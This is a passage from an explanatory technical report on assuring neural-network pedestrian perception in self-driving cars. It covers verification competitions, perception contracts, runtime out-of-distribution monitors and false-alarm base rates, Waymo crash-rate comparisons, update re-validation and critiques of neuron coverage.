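One reply is to verify the classifier against changes that occur in real driving. Engineers write a second program that turns a few numbers, such as fog thickness or camera angle, into an altered image, and they feed its output to the classifier. The verifier then checks the combined system over a range of those numbers. This range has a handful of dimensions instead of thousands, and the check covers only images that the second program can produce.

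The 2026 competition included several sets of problems of this type. In one set, a generator slants handwritten digits. The winner solved all 72 problems, proving 64 and refuting eight. In another set, which is closer to driving, one network generates camera images of a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the true distance. The winner proved eight of the 21 properties and refuted 12.

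A third set concerns a moving camera that photographs indoor objects. The winner proved 93 of 100 properties and refuted six. However, the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. A car's camera moves far more than that whenever the car brakes. The competition version also lets each pixel vary within its own range, so a counterexample may be an image that no camera position could produce.

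These proofs cover only the images that the program can produce. If a fog generator never dims headlights correctly, the proof does not cover real headlights in fog. Engineers also cannot model a change they have not thought of, so the proofs again leave out the unexpected costume.

### Perception contracts

A second reply is to use a perception contract, which states how wrong perception can be while the controlled vehicle still stays safe. This avoids having to define a pedestrian or a vehicle in terms of pixels.

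Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Ignoring reaction time, it needs 40 metres to stop. If it brakes when the measured distance is 45 metres, it stops in time as long as perception never overestimates the distance by more than 12.5%. If perception overestimated the distance by 15%, the car would start braking at about 39 metres and hit the vehicle.

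Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract M as a function that gives, for each true state x of the vehicle and its surroundings, the set of measurements that perception may return. M has to meet two conditions:

1. Conformance: in every safe state and every environment covered, the actual measurement lies in M(x).
2. Correctness: whichever measurement in M(x) the controller receives, the vehicle's next state is still safe.

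Engineers can prove the second condition from the controller's code and a model of how the car moves, without looking inside the neural network. Researchers have done this for lane keeping. But they check the first condition on data, so the statistical limits of testing apply to it.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore uses probabilities instead of a fixed error limit. It verifies a model whose probabilities may lie anywhere within stated ranges, then validates the system in the environment where it will operate.

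Contracts work better for errors in measurements such as distance than for missed objects. If perception can miss a pedestrian, the contract has to permit a report of "no pedestrian" when one is there. To stay safe under that contract, the car has to drive as though someone might always be there.

### Correcting perception while driving

Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse while the car is moving. The true state is unknown on the road, so they work out which true states could have produced the measurement. In the braking example, if perception may be wrong by 12.5% either way, a measurement of 45 metres could mean any distance from 40 to 51 metres. The correction module picks the riskiest possibility, 40 metres, and the controller acts as if it were true.

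Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if three assumptions hold. The controller must be safe when perception is perfect, the true state must always be among the possibilities, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The third assumption is natural for braking, because braking that stops a car within 40 metres also stops it within 50. It is less obvious for steering, because a correction for a car near the left edge of the lane would push a car on the right side towards the right edge. They chose the weights in their risk measure by trial and error.

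They tested the method in CARLA, an open driving simulator, on a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. A YOLO detector found the vehicle ahead and a second network, LaneNet, found the lane. To learn which true states could lie behind a measurement, they trained another neural network on 5,000 pairs of measurements and true states, collected during three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather. The tests combined three roads, three controllers and six weather conditions, which makes 54 scenarios:

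| Perception | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Perfect measurements from the simulator | 54 |
| Learned perception alone | 9 |
| Learned perception with correction | 42 |

The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios (73%) safe. In these, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect measurements, so it did not stay safe simply by stopping.

The other 12 scenarios remained unsafe. Miao and colleagues found that in all of them the true state had been outside the predicted set at some point, so the proof no longer applied. On data that the prediction network was not trained on, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. That rate is far too low to support a claim about rare failures, although a single time outside the set does not necessarily cause a crash.

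The results also depended strongly on the controller. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 with a second and six with the third. All 45 failures happened in the five conditions with fog or rain, which the team had deliberately made extreme. A developer could have avoided them all by restricting the ODD to clear weather. The experiment shows that the method can work in a simulator, but it included no pedestrians or real car.

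### Who can use these proofs?

Proofs are most useful to researchers, who want to know whether one verifier is faster than another or whether a training method makes networks more robust. Both can be tested well on a fixed network with a precisely defined input region. An approval authority, however, has to decide whether to allow a vehicle on real roads. To use a proof for that decision, it would need an argument connecting small pixel changes to a hazard such as a missed pedestrian, and usually nobody has one. It would also need the exact network, a verifier it can trust and a new proof after every retraining.

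Verification helps developers in narrower ways. A counterexample gives them a concrete image to examine. If a supplier guarantees that sensor noise stays within two brightness steps, a robustness proof covers all such noise for the images checked. A new version of VNN-LIB, the language for specifying properties to verifiers, allows statements about several networks at once, so developers may also be able to check whether a compressed classifier always gives the same label as the original within a region.

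The gain is largest when the inputs are physical quantities instead of pixels, because engineers can then write the real requirement directly. For the competition, the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. One type of property requires the predicted life to stay within a stated range whenever the sensor readings are within given limits. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and refuting 17. Collins proposed the problems because aviation authorities expect rigorous verification before approving safety-critical functions. In a car, this approach would suit a learned component that chooses braking force from speed and distance much better than it would suit the pedestrian classifier that supplies the distance.

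## What has to be watched once the vehicle is in service?

Evidence gathered before release applies to one version of the classifier and to the conditions engineers foresaw. In service, the vehicle encounters new kinds of vehicle and people in costumes no engineer thought of, and the developer replaces the software. Onboard runtime monitors can react to an unfamiliar scene within a fraction of a second. Other problems show up only when the developer or a regulator compares records from the whole fleet.

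### How a runtime monitor works

An input can be unfamiliar for several reasons. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the classifier's operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is within the ODD, but the training set may contain too few images of it. The classifier may also have failed to learn a sign that the training set did cover. A monitor that checks only location and weather would flag none of these signs while the car was in Europe.

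The simplest monitor uses the classifier's own confidence. The network produces a raw score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns these scores into numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in class k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The monitor raises an alarm when the network's highest confidence falls below a threshold. This takes almost no extra computing, but networks often give high confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training data. One reason is that softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. Scores of 14, 11 and 10 give 94% confidence in the first class, and so do scores of 4, 1 and 0, although the second set of scores reflects a much weaker response. Some monitors therefore use the raw scores directly. In a comparison of five such measures that Hodge and colleagues cite, none was best on every data set, and the simple confidence score did best overall.

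A second type of monitor measures distance in feature space. Just before its final step, the network has reduced the image to a list of numbers, called features. Engineers record the average features μ of the training images in each class and the matrix S, which describes how the features vary together. For a new image with features v, the monitor calculates the Mahalanobis distance d to the nearest class:

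d² = (v − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − μ)

With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the feature averages 10 in pedestrian images, with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 18 is four standard deviations away and would probably trigger an alarm. The method fails when an unfamiliar object has familiar features, such as a shape and texture similar to those of a known object.

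SMIRK's monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder learns from the training images, it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor raises an alarm when the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, is large. This works less well for images near the edge of the training distribution, but combining the reconstruction error with the Mahalanobis distance can help.

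Monitors can also compare the outputs of different sensors. If the radar tracks something 30 metres ahead and the camera system detects nothing there, at least one of them is wrong. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes Waymo's sixth-generation vehicles, which have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, about 42% fewer sensors than the previous generation. The survey concludes that the case for their integrity now depends more on each sensor's self-monitoring and on consistency checks between sensor types. These checks cannot detect a person whom all the sensors miss.

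An uncertainty wrapper estimates how likely the classifier is to be wrong in the current conditions. Suppose testers found that the classifier misses 1% of pedestrians in heavy rain at night and 0.01% in dry daylight. The wrapper reads the rain sensor and the clock and attaches the matching miss rate to each result, so the planner can drive more cautiously when the rate is high. The wrapper relies on engineers having identified the conditions that affect the classifier's accuracy.

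### What should the vehicle do after an alarm?

According to Kläs and colleagues, the vehicle can respond by switching to a second channel that performs less well but has stronger safety evidence, slowing down, asking a human driver to take over, or carrying out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the braking distance from about 19 metres to 7, if the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. This gives the classifier more images of an unclear object before the car has to brake.

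The right response to an alarm depends on what it means. SMIRK ignores any detection that its monitor rejects. A vehicle without an attentive driver would usually need to treat an unfamiliar object in its path as an obstacle instead, until it has better information.

Hodge and colleagues warn against equating unfamiliar with unsafe. A vehicle can often drive safely past something it has never seen, such as an unusual advertising balloon beside the road, but it can also miss a pedestrian in an ordinary image. They criticise researchers who judge how safely a system will operate by how accurately its monitor spots unfamiliar inputs.

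### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a camera takes 30 frames a second and one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. A monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar frames and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. In an hour, this gives:

| Frames | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 11 | 10 |
| Familiar | 107,989 | 5,399 |
| All | 108,000 | 5,409 |

Only about one alarm in 530 is correct, even though the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar frames. A car that braked at every alarm would brake one and a half times a second. This happens because unfamiliar frames have a low base rate, and the share of correct alarms falls further as these frames become rarer.

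For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one familiar frame in 10,500, a rate 500 times lower. Engineers can reduce false alarms by moving the alarm threshold, but the monitor then detects fewer unfamiliar frames.

They can also require several alarms in a row. Waiting for five frames takes a sixth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres. If false alarms were independent, five in a row would occur about once in 30 hours, but they tend to cluster, as misses do. If a reflection on a wet road typically triggers the monitor for a second, the 5,400 false alarms come in 180 runs of 30 frames, and the five-frame rule removes none of those runs.

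Combining two monitors helps if they make different errors. With two independent monitors of the same quality, false alarms fall to about 270 an hour, though detection also falls, to 90%. Engineers can also limit alarms to the parts of the image that matter for driving. Hodge and colleagues describe a method that estimates uncertainty only for those parts, so a strange object on a balcony need not affect the car.

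Finally, the car's response can depend on the strength of the alarm. The car might slow slightly after a weak alarm and stop only after a strong, lasting one. Developers can also store images from weak alarms for later review, without the car reacting. Reviewers would still have to look through about 530 images to find one that is truly unfamiliar.

### The monitor needs evidence of its own

A developer who claims that a monitor catches some of the classifier's misses has to test that claim too. A better classifier makes this harder because it produces fewer misses to test the monitor on. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90% of misses, the test must include at least 29 misses, even if the monitor catches them all. For a classifier that just meets the illustrative pedestrian budget, finding 29 representative misses would take about 2.9 million encounters. Developers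 can produce misses faster by adding fog or noise to images, but these artificial misses may be easier or harder for the monitor to catch than real ones.

Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to justify a detection rate for unfamiliar inputs. Testers can measure false alarms and compare monitors, but they cannot establish what share of unfamiliar inputs a monitor will catch in service, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the ODD. Kläs and colleagues still recommend such monitors as a last line of defence, but advise against assuming any benefit from them in a failure budget.

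Simpler checks can also raise the miss rate tolerated in the test. In the stop-sign example, half of all use outside the ODD happens because the car has left Germany. A GPS check catches 99% of those cases, or 49.5% of all use outside the ODD, which raises the tolerated miss rate from 0.21% to 0.25%. The developer can estimate the check's performance from ordinary location data, because a border is much easier to define than an unfamiliar image.

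Benchmark results are a weak substitute for evidence from the vehicle's own roads. A monitor's performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar images the testers choose, and Hodge and colleagues note that monitors do much worse on images that closely resemble the training data than on obviously different ones. In a study they cite, researchers trained 20 detection methods on unreliable labels and found a clear overall drop in performance that they could not easily predict. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable requirement for the monitor, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate.

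Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British safety consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for arguing that a system with learned components is safe. Their monitor template has separate guards for the environment, the health of the system and its behaviour. It also lists "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail. One defeater for SMIRK would be that the monitor rejects people in unfamiliar clothing, as it apparently did with the construction worker. The developer would then have to test the monitor separately for each group of pedestrians, as with the classifier.

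### Safety performance indicators

A monitor deals with one scene at a time, while safety performance indicators draw on many journeys. For the pedestrian classifier, a developer might use these, with invented thresholds:

| Claim | Indicator | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|
| Few pedestrians enter the braking path | Such pedestrians per 1,000 km | More than 1 |
| The vehicle detects them early | Share of encounters that need hard braking | More than 1 in 1,000 |
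| Labels are stable enough for tracking | Label changes per encounter | More than 0.1 on average |
| The monitor rarely disturbs driving | Unnecessary braking per 1,000 km | More than 0.05 |

These indicators respond much sooner than collision counts. The fleet of 100 cars from the earlier example has about 3,650 encounters a month. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the developer assumed, the first indicator shows it within weeks. A classifier that exactly meets the budget would miss about one pedestrian every 27 months, so a collision count would show nothing useful for years.

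Some indicators are difficult to measure because the vehicle does not log people it fails to detect. Developers can find some of these misses afterwards. When the classifier recognises someone at 15 metres, they can trace that person back through earlier frames to find when recognition should have begun. They can also compare camera recordings with lidar to find people the camera system never recognised. Developers still need human reviewers to label a random sample of journeys, because both methods start from something the vehicle detected.

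An indicator is useful only if it changes before people get hurt. Developers can check this by calculating it for recorded crashes, near-crashes and ordinary driving. The base-rate problem applies here too, because near-crashes are rare. If one encounter in 1,000 is a near-crash, and an indicator flags 90% of near-crashes and 1% of ordinary encounters, more than nine in ten flagged encounters will be ordinary. The indicator can still reveal a change across the fleet, but a flag is poor evidence that a particular encounter was dangerous.

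### How Waymo's crash rates compare with those of human drivers

Waymo's fleet is now large enough for statistical comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed journal paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crash data from reports that US law requires. They calculated the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and miles driven, for the same types of vehicle and road in the same areas.

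Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer of these with injuries (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with airbag deployments (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also fell significantly, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

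Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026:

| Crash type | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% fewer |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93% fewer |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 86% fewer |

The result for serious injuries rests on about three Waymo crashes, against 58 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. For pedestrians, seven crashes against an expected 93 give an interval of about 84% to 97%. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. RAND calculated that a test based on deaths would take 275 million miles even if no one died, and the fleet has only now driven about that far.

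Independent researchers also found fewer crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By this standard, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a reduction of 68% (interval 60% to 75%).

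Teoh and colleagues counted two crashes in which a Waymo car drove into the back of another vehicle, a rate 91% lower than that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times. That rate was 40% lower than for human drivers, but the uncertainty interval just included no difference. The sample was too small to show much about vulnerable road users. It contained one crash with a pedestrian, and the data are compatible with anything from a 97% reduction to a 69% increase in such crashes.

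### Are these comparisons fair?

Companies must report even minor crashes, while human drivers often don't report their crashes. Waymo therefore assumes that police records leave out 32% of human injury crashes and raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments. The lack of correction probably favours human drivers, so differences in reporting cannot explain the main result.

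The choice of geographical benchmark has a larger effect. In San Francisco, Waymo compares itself with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Part of the gap comes from the correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest probably comes from location, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. With the lower benchmark, Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would be 47% below the human rate instead of 90%. The comparison is rough because the two sources cover different years and count injuries differently. Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate with either benchmark, but the size of the difference is much less certain than the statistical intervals suggest.

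Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed, about half of Waymo's cars had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect for several companies combined. Someone was injured in 28% of all ADS crashes, 44% of ADS crashes with people on board, and 66% of human-driver crashes. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference in severity between ADS and human-driver crashes. Jang cautions that trips with passengers may also differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

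Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It adds that airbags deploy whether or not a car is empty, and that airbag crashes have fallen just as much. This is a good answer for crashes in general, but the injury figures are still lower partly because fewer people were in the cars. That benefits the public but is unrelated to the quality of the driving.

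The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider it a legitimate baseline but stress that beating it does not make a vehicle "safe". Waymo answers that the average shows its effect on current road safety, and that nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than newer cars, a stricter benchmark. The main comparison also does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

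The crash reports are themselves hard to use. Teoh and colleagues narrowed 1,692 records to 736 relevant crashes by hand, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang used a language model to classify the crash descriptions, which the companies write. Data on the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang concludes that the model's classifications followed the companies' account of events. Tows are an unreliable sign of severity because operators also tow undamaged cars that cannot resume driving.

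Most companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Trends are also hard to interpret because the US regulator raised the reporting threshold for minor damage in June 2025. A later fall in reported crashes could mean only that companies no longer have to report small scrapes.

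### What fleet averages miss

A vehicle with a low crash rate can still have a serious fault in one situation. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles repeatedly failed to slow down or stop for school buses. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. A car that drives past usually hits nobody, so the crash rate does not include the failure. A classifier can correctly label the bus as a vehicle without recognising that its stop sign is out.

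To find such a fault, the developer has to count how many stopped school buses the fleet meets and how many of them its cars pass illegally. If the cars illegally passed 20 out of 1,000, the failure rate would be 2%, no matter how few crashes the fleet had. By the 3/n rule, the fleet would have to meet about 3,000 stopped buses without illegally passing any to show that the rate is below one in 1,000.

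Interference with emergency services also does not show up in crash data. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, called on companies to fix the problems that make their cars obstruct first responders. Claims Journal quotes him as saying "this is not acceptable", because emergency crews do not bring extra people to move a stranded car. A car that blocks a fire engine can lead to a death in a building several streets away without hitting anything. Developers therefore need tests with flashing lights, flares, cones and hand signals, and records of how long each car obstructed a crew.

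Waymo also recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its published comparison covers only surface streets, so it could not have revealed a problem on freeways. The company also does not break down its crash figures by pedestrians' clothing or age. The NTSB is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. A single crash can reveal a weakness for the developer to test for, even though it is not enough to establish a crash rate for children.

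Averages can also hide a bad update. Waymo has had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over its whole history. Suppose a new software version doubles this rate and drives 5 million miles. The historical average rises only to 0.68, still 82% below the benchmark. Measuring the new version separately helps, but the evidence is still weak. It would be expected to have about seven injury crashes in that distance, compared with about three at the old rate, but seven or more would occur by chance at the old rate about one time in 18.

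### What a software update does to earlier evidence

Evidence loses value even if the developer changes nothing. In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues assume that the probability of use outside the ODD rises over time, because authorities redesign signs and new types of vehicle appear. If that probability doubles from the original one image in 2,000, the tolerated miss rate in the test falls from 0.15% to 0.10%. Once it reaches one in 500, it equals the total failure probability allowed, so no test result could be good enough.

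An update can invalidate evidence overnight. Retraining changes many weights at once, so a change meant to improve detection of cyclists may make the classifier worse at recognising people with umbrellas. It also changes the features that a distance-based monitor measures, and the old alarm threshold may no longer suit them. Which tests the developer has to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | What is no longer certain | What to repeat |
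|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Miss rates, proofs and monitor thresholds | Tests for each group of pedestrians, tests of whole encounters, proofs, monitor tests, whole-vehicle tests |
| New camera | Also whether the training images match what the car records | The same tests on new recordings, and checks of data coverage |
| New planning or braking rules | Which classifier errors the vehicle can tolerate | Whole-vehicle tests; classifier tests too if the car now sees different situations |
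| New alarm threshold | Detection and false-alarm rates | Monitor tests and whole-vehicle tests |
| New city | The operational profile and coverage of local conditions | Data checks, tests on local recordings, counts of encounters |

Comparing average miss rates does not show whether an updated classifier fails in new situations. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 20 of the same 10,000 test pedestrians, but 15 of the new version's misses are people the old one detected. The miss rate is unchanged, yet the vehicle now fails in 15 situations that it used to handle. Developers should run both versions on the same recordings and examine every new miss. They also need fresh test data for each release.

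The new version can then run in "shadow mode", in which it processes live sensor data but does not control the car. This shows where its decisions differ from the old version's without putting the public at risk. Shadow mode cannot show how other road users would respond to the new version's driving, so a developer might next release the update to a few cars, and release it more widely only if the indicators stay within their thresholds. A small trial can still miss a serious fault that appears only in rare situations.

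Bloomfield and colleagues include a template for such changes, in which the developer has to argue that the planned changes are adequate, that engineers implemented and deployed them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is sound. A faulty update system could send the wrong version to every car at once. When the operating conditions have shifted, Hodge and colleagues require developers to go back to the system's specification, revise the ODD and the safety evidence, and often retrain both the classifier and its monitor.

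Waymo says it evaluates every new software release against acceptance criteria before deployment, but its public crash comparison pools all releases because smaller groups give less statistical power. Waymo argues that recent miles make up most of the total and that researchers have long pooled different versions of safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking. The pooled data are reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect on road safety, but they are much weaker evidence about the latest release, especially after a hardware change such as the new sensor set.

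Outsiders can already sort some crashes by software version. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance pricing, grouped 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 into three versions. But Waymo publishes its miles by city, not by version, and the study had to estimate even the total miles for the period, at about 116 million. If companies published monthly miles for each version and city, a regulator could check whether crash rates rose after an update.

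## What do researchers need before they can say an assurance method works?

A researcher who proposes a new testing method makes a broader claim than a developer who tests a single pedestrian classifier. The researcher claims that one type of evidence predicts a safety outcome, even on systems that weren't used to develop the method. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, asks researchers to support such claims by showing that their methods reduce the overall rate of safety-related failures. He observes that machine learning researchers have mostly optimised individual properties of models instead, which leaves it unclear whether their methods could ever make a system safe enough.

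### What a fair test involves

To show that a new score identifies dangerous pedestrian classifiers, a researcher needs to test it on classifiers with known faults, such as one trained without night images and one trained without images of children. The score fails the test if it does not flag them. The researcher should also compare the new method with the same number of randomly selected images, because larger test sets reveal more faults however the images are chosen. Other researchers need the data and models to repeat the comparison, ideally on classifiers that the inventor never saw.

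The researcher also has to state the operational design domain (ODD) and the operational profile, because the same error can matter more in one situation than in another. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) compares equally probable perception failures in different driving situations. At high speed, failures on open stretches of road reduced safety more than failures at intersections. At low speed, the reverse was true.

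Finally, the test has to measure an outcome for the whole vehicle. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a direct way to do this by inserting known perception errors into a simulated vehicle and counting collisions. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects and delays significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought the vehicle closer to others but did not significantly increase collisions in the scenario tested.

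Collisions are often too rare to show which method is safer. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tests a method for deciding where in the image a detector should run, using 465 simulated drives per method. The new method had two preventable collisions, and one of the methods it was compared with had eight. If the two were equally good and the drives were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine. The experiment would need about 1,000 drives per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. The new method caused significantly less unnecessary hard braking than the others, and the paper limits its conclusion to braking behaviour.

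### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is a good example of a plausible method that other researchers then tested. Testers of ordinary software measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run. This is of little use for a neural network because every image passes through much the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed counting neurons instead:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image ÷ all neurons

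If a test set activates 700 of a network's 1,000 neurons, coverage is 70%. The idea is that an inactive neuron, like an untested line of code, may hide a fault. Unlike code coverage, the measure varies between networks. MNIST's 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

A neuron counts as covered after a single activation, whether or not the network classified the image correctly, and no neuron has to correspond to a condition such as darkness. Researchers therefore need to check whether, among test sets of equal size, those with higher coverage find more faults.

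*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports a test of this kind, using 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. The sets had different shares of adversarial images, which are images altered to cause errors. For a refined coverage measure based on how neurons influence each other, the correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial images was −0.54, so test sets with more of these images tended to have lower coverage. None of five other coverage measures had a moderate or strong positive correlation with that share either.

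*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compares coverage with the number of faults that selected test sets found, and reports few significant correlations. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tests whether networks with higher coverage on the same test set are more robust. On one robustness score they were slightly less robust, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. This result is weaker evidence against coverage, because a test set can be good at revealing faults even if its coverage doesn't show how good the network is.

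In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated an earlier comparison. They confirmed that searching for images that raise coverage uncovers fewer defects than gradient-based attacks, which calculate the pixel changes most likely to cause an error. However, retraining against such attacks did not repair the defects that the coverage search had found. Supporters of coverage can therefore reply that it may help developers find additional faults, even if a high percentage is little evidence of safety.

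The other reply is that researchers have been measuring coverage of the wrong thing. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) measures coverage of "critical pathways", chains of neurons that it links to faulty behaviour, and finds that tests covering more of them fail more often. That is encouraging for debugging, but some correlation is to be expected if the method selects pathways because they are active during failures.

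Yuan and colleagues proposed a more elaborate successor, Neural Coverage (NLC), in 2023. It has no threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, individually and together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) showed that this creates a new problem, because adding images to a test set can lower its score. If two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

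NLC's designers avoid this by ignoring any image that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the images. In the example, it is 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if the smaller ones do. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

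Kim and colleagues also questioned how Yuan and colleagues had validated NLC. Yuan and colleagues assumed that ordinary test images should score higher than a smaller set of slightly altered images that the network still labels as before, and they treated NLC's matching ranking as evidence in its favour. Kim and colleagues checked the assumption with 101 mutants, copies of a network into which a tool had inserted typical developer mistakes. The ordinary images exposed 44 mutants and the altered images exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the result undermines the assumption that they are clearly worse.

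Neuron coverage therefore cannot support a decision to release a pedestrian classifier. The evidence is limited, however, because these experiments tested image classifiers rather than vehicles. Kim and colleagues also note that work on coverage has relied mainly on adversarial images as examples of faults, and that researchers still lack a comprehensive collection of real faults. This evidence does not apply to the coverage tables used in AMLAS, which count road conditions rather than neurons.

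### Do benchmark scores predict safe driving?

Researchers usually rank object detectors by average precision, which summarises precision and recall across confidence thresholds. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), another common measure named after a public driving dataset, also counts errors in position, size, direction and speed. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises such scores for treating all errors equally, so that missing a distant parked car can count as much as missing one on a collision course. In an example from *EPSM* (2025), a detector never recognises a car approaching from the left that is about to hit the detector's own vehicle, yet its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

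To find out how much this matters, researchers run detectors in closed loop, where a simulated vehicle acts on the detector's output and the scene changes in response. In open-loop tests, they compare a system's output with a recording, so the system can't affect what happens next.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested 16 lidar detectors in the CARLA simulator. They ran each detector with the same planning software on the same 36 routes, which were about 1.5 km long. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, ran detectors with an automatic emergency braking function and added their own score, which checks whether the detector's box covers the side of the object that faces the vehicle. If a car is 20 metres away, a box at 22 metres lowers the score, but a box at 18 metres does not, because the vehicle would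 only brake early.

The two teams found these correlations with the number or rate of collisions, ignoring the sign:

| Score | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| NDS | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Average precision, weighted towards near objects | 0.96 | Not reported |
| Average change in the planned path caused by detection errors | 0.77 | Not reported |
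| NDS combined with the new coverage score | Not reported | 0.93 |

These correlations are high, so benchmark scores are useful for rejecting poor detectors. They also save time. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate the scores but three days to test one detector in the simulator.

The results are less helpful for choosing between two good detectors. With 16 detectors, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, which is too wide to show which of the first three scores is best. Schreier and colleagues also included a half-trained version of each detector, and a wide range of quality tends to raise correlations. They calculated the detection scores from the same simulated drives in which they counted collisions, whereas a real benchmark uses separate recordings. They acknowledge that another planner might depend on different information.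 Liao and colleagues tested their own score, so it still needs a trial by others, on other detectors.

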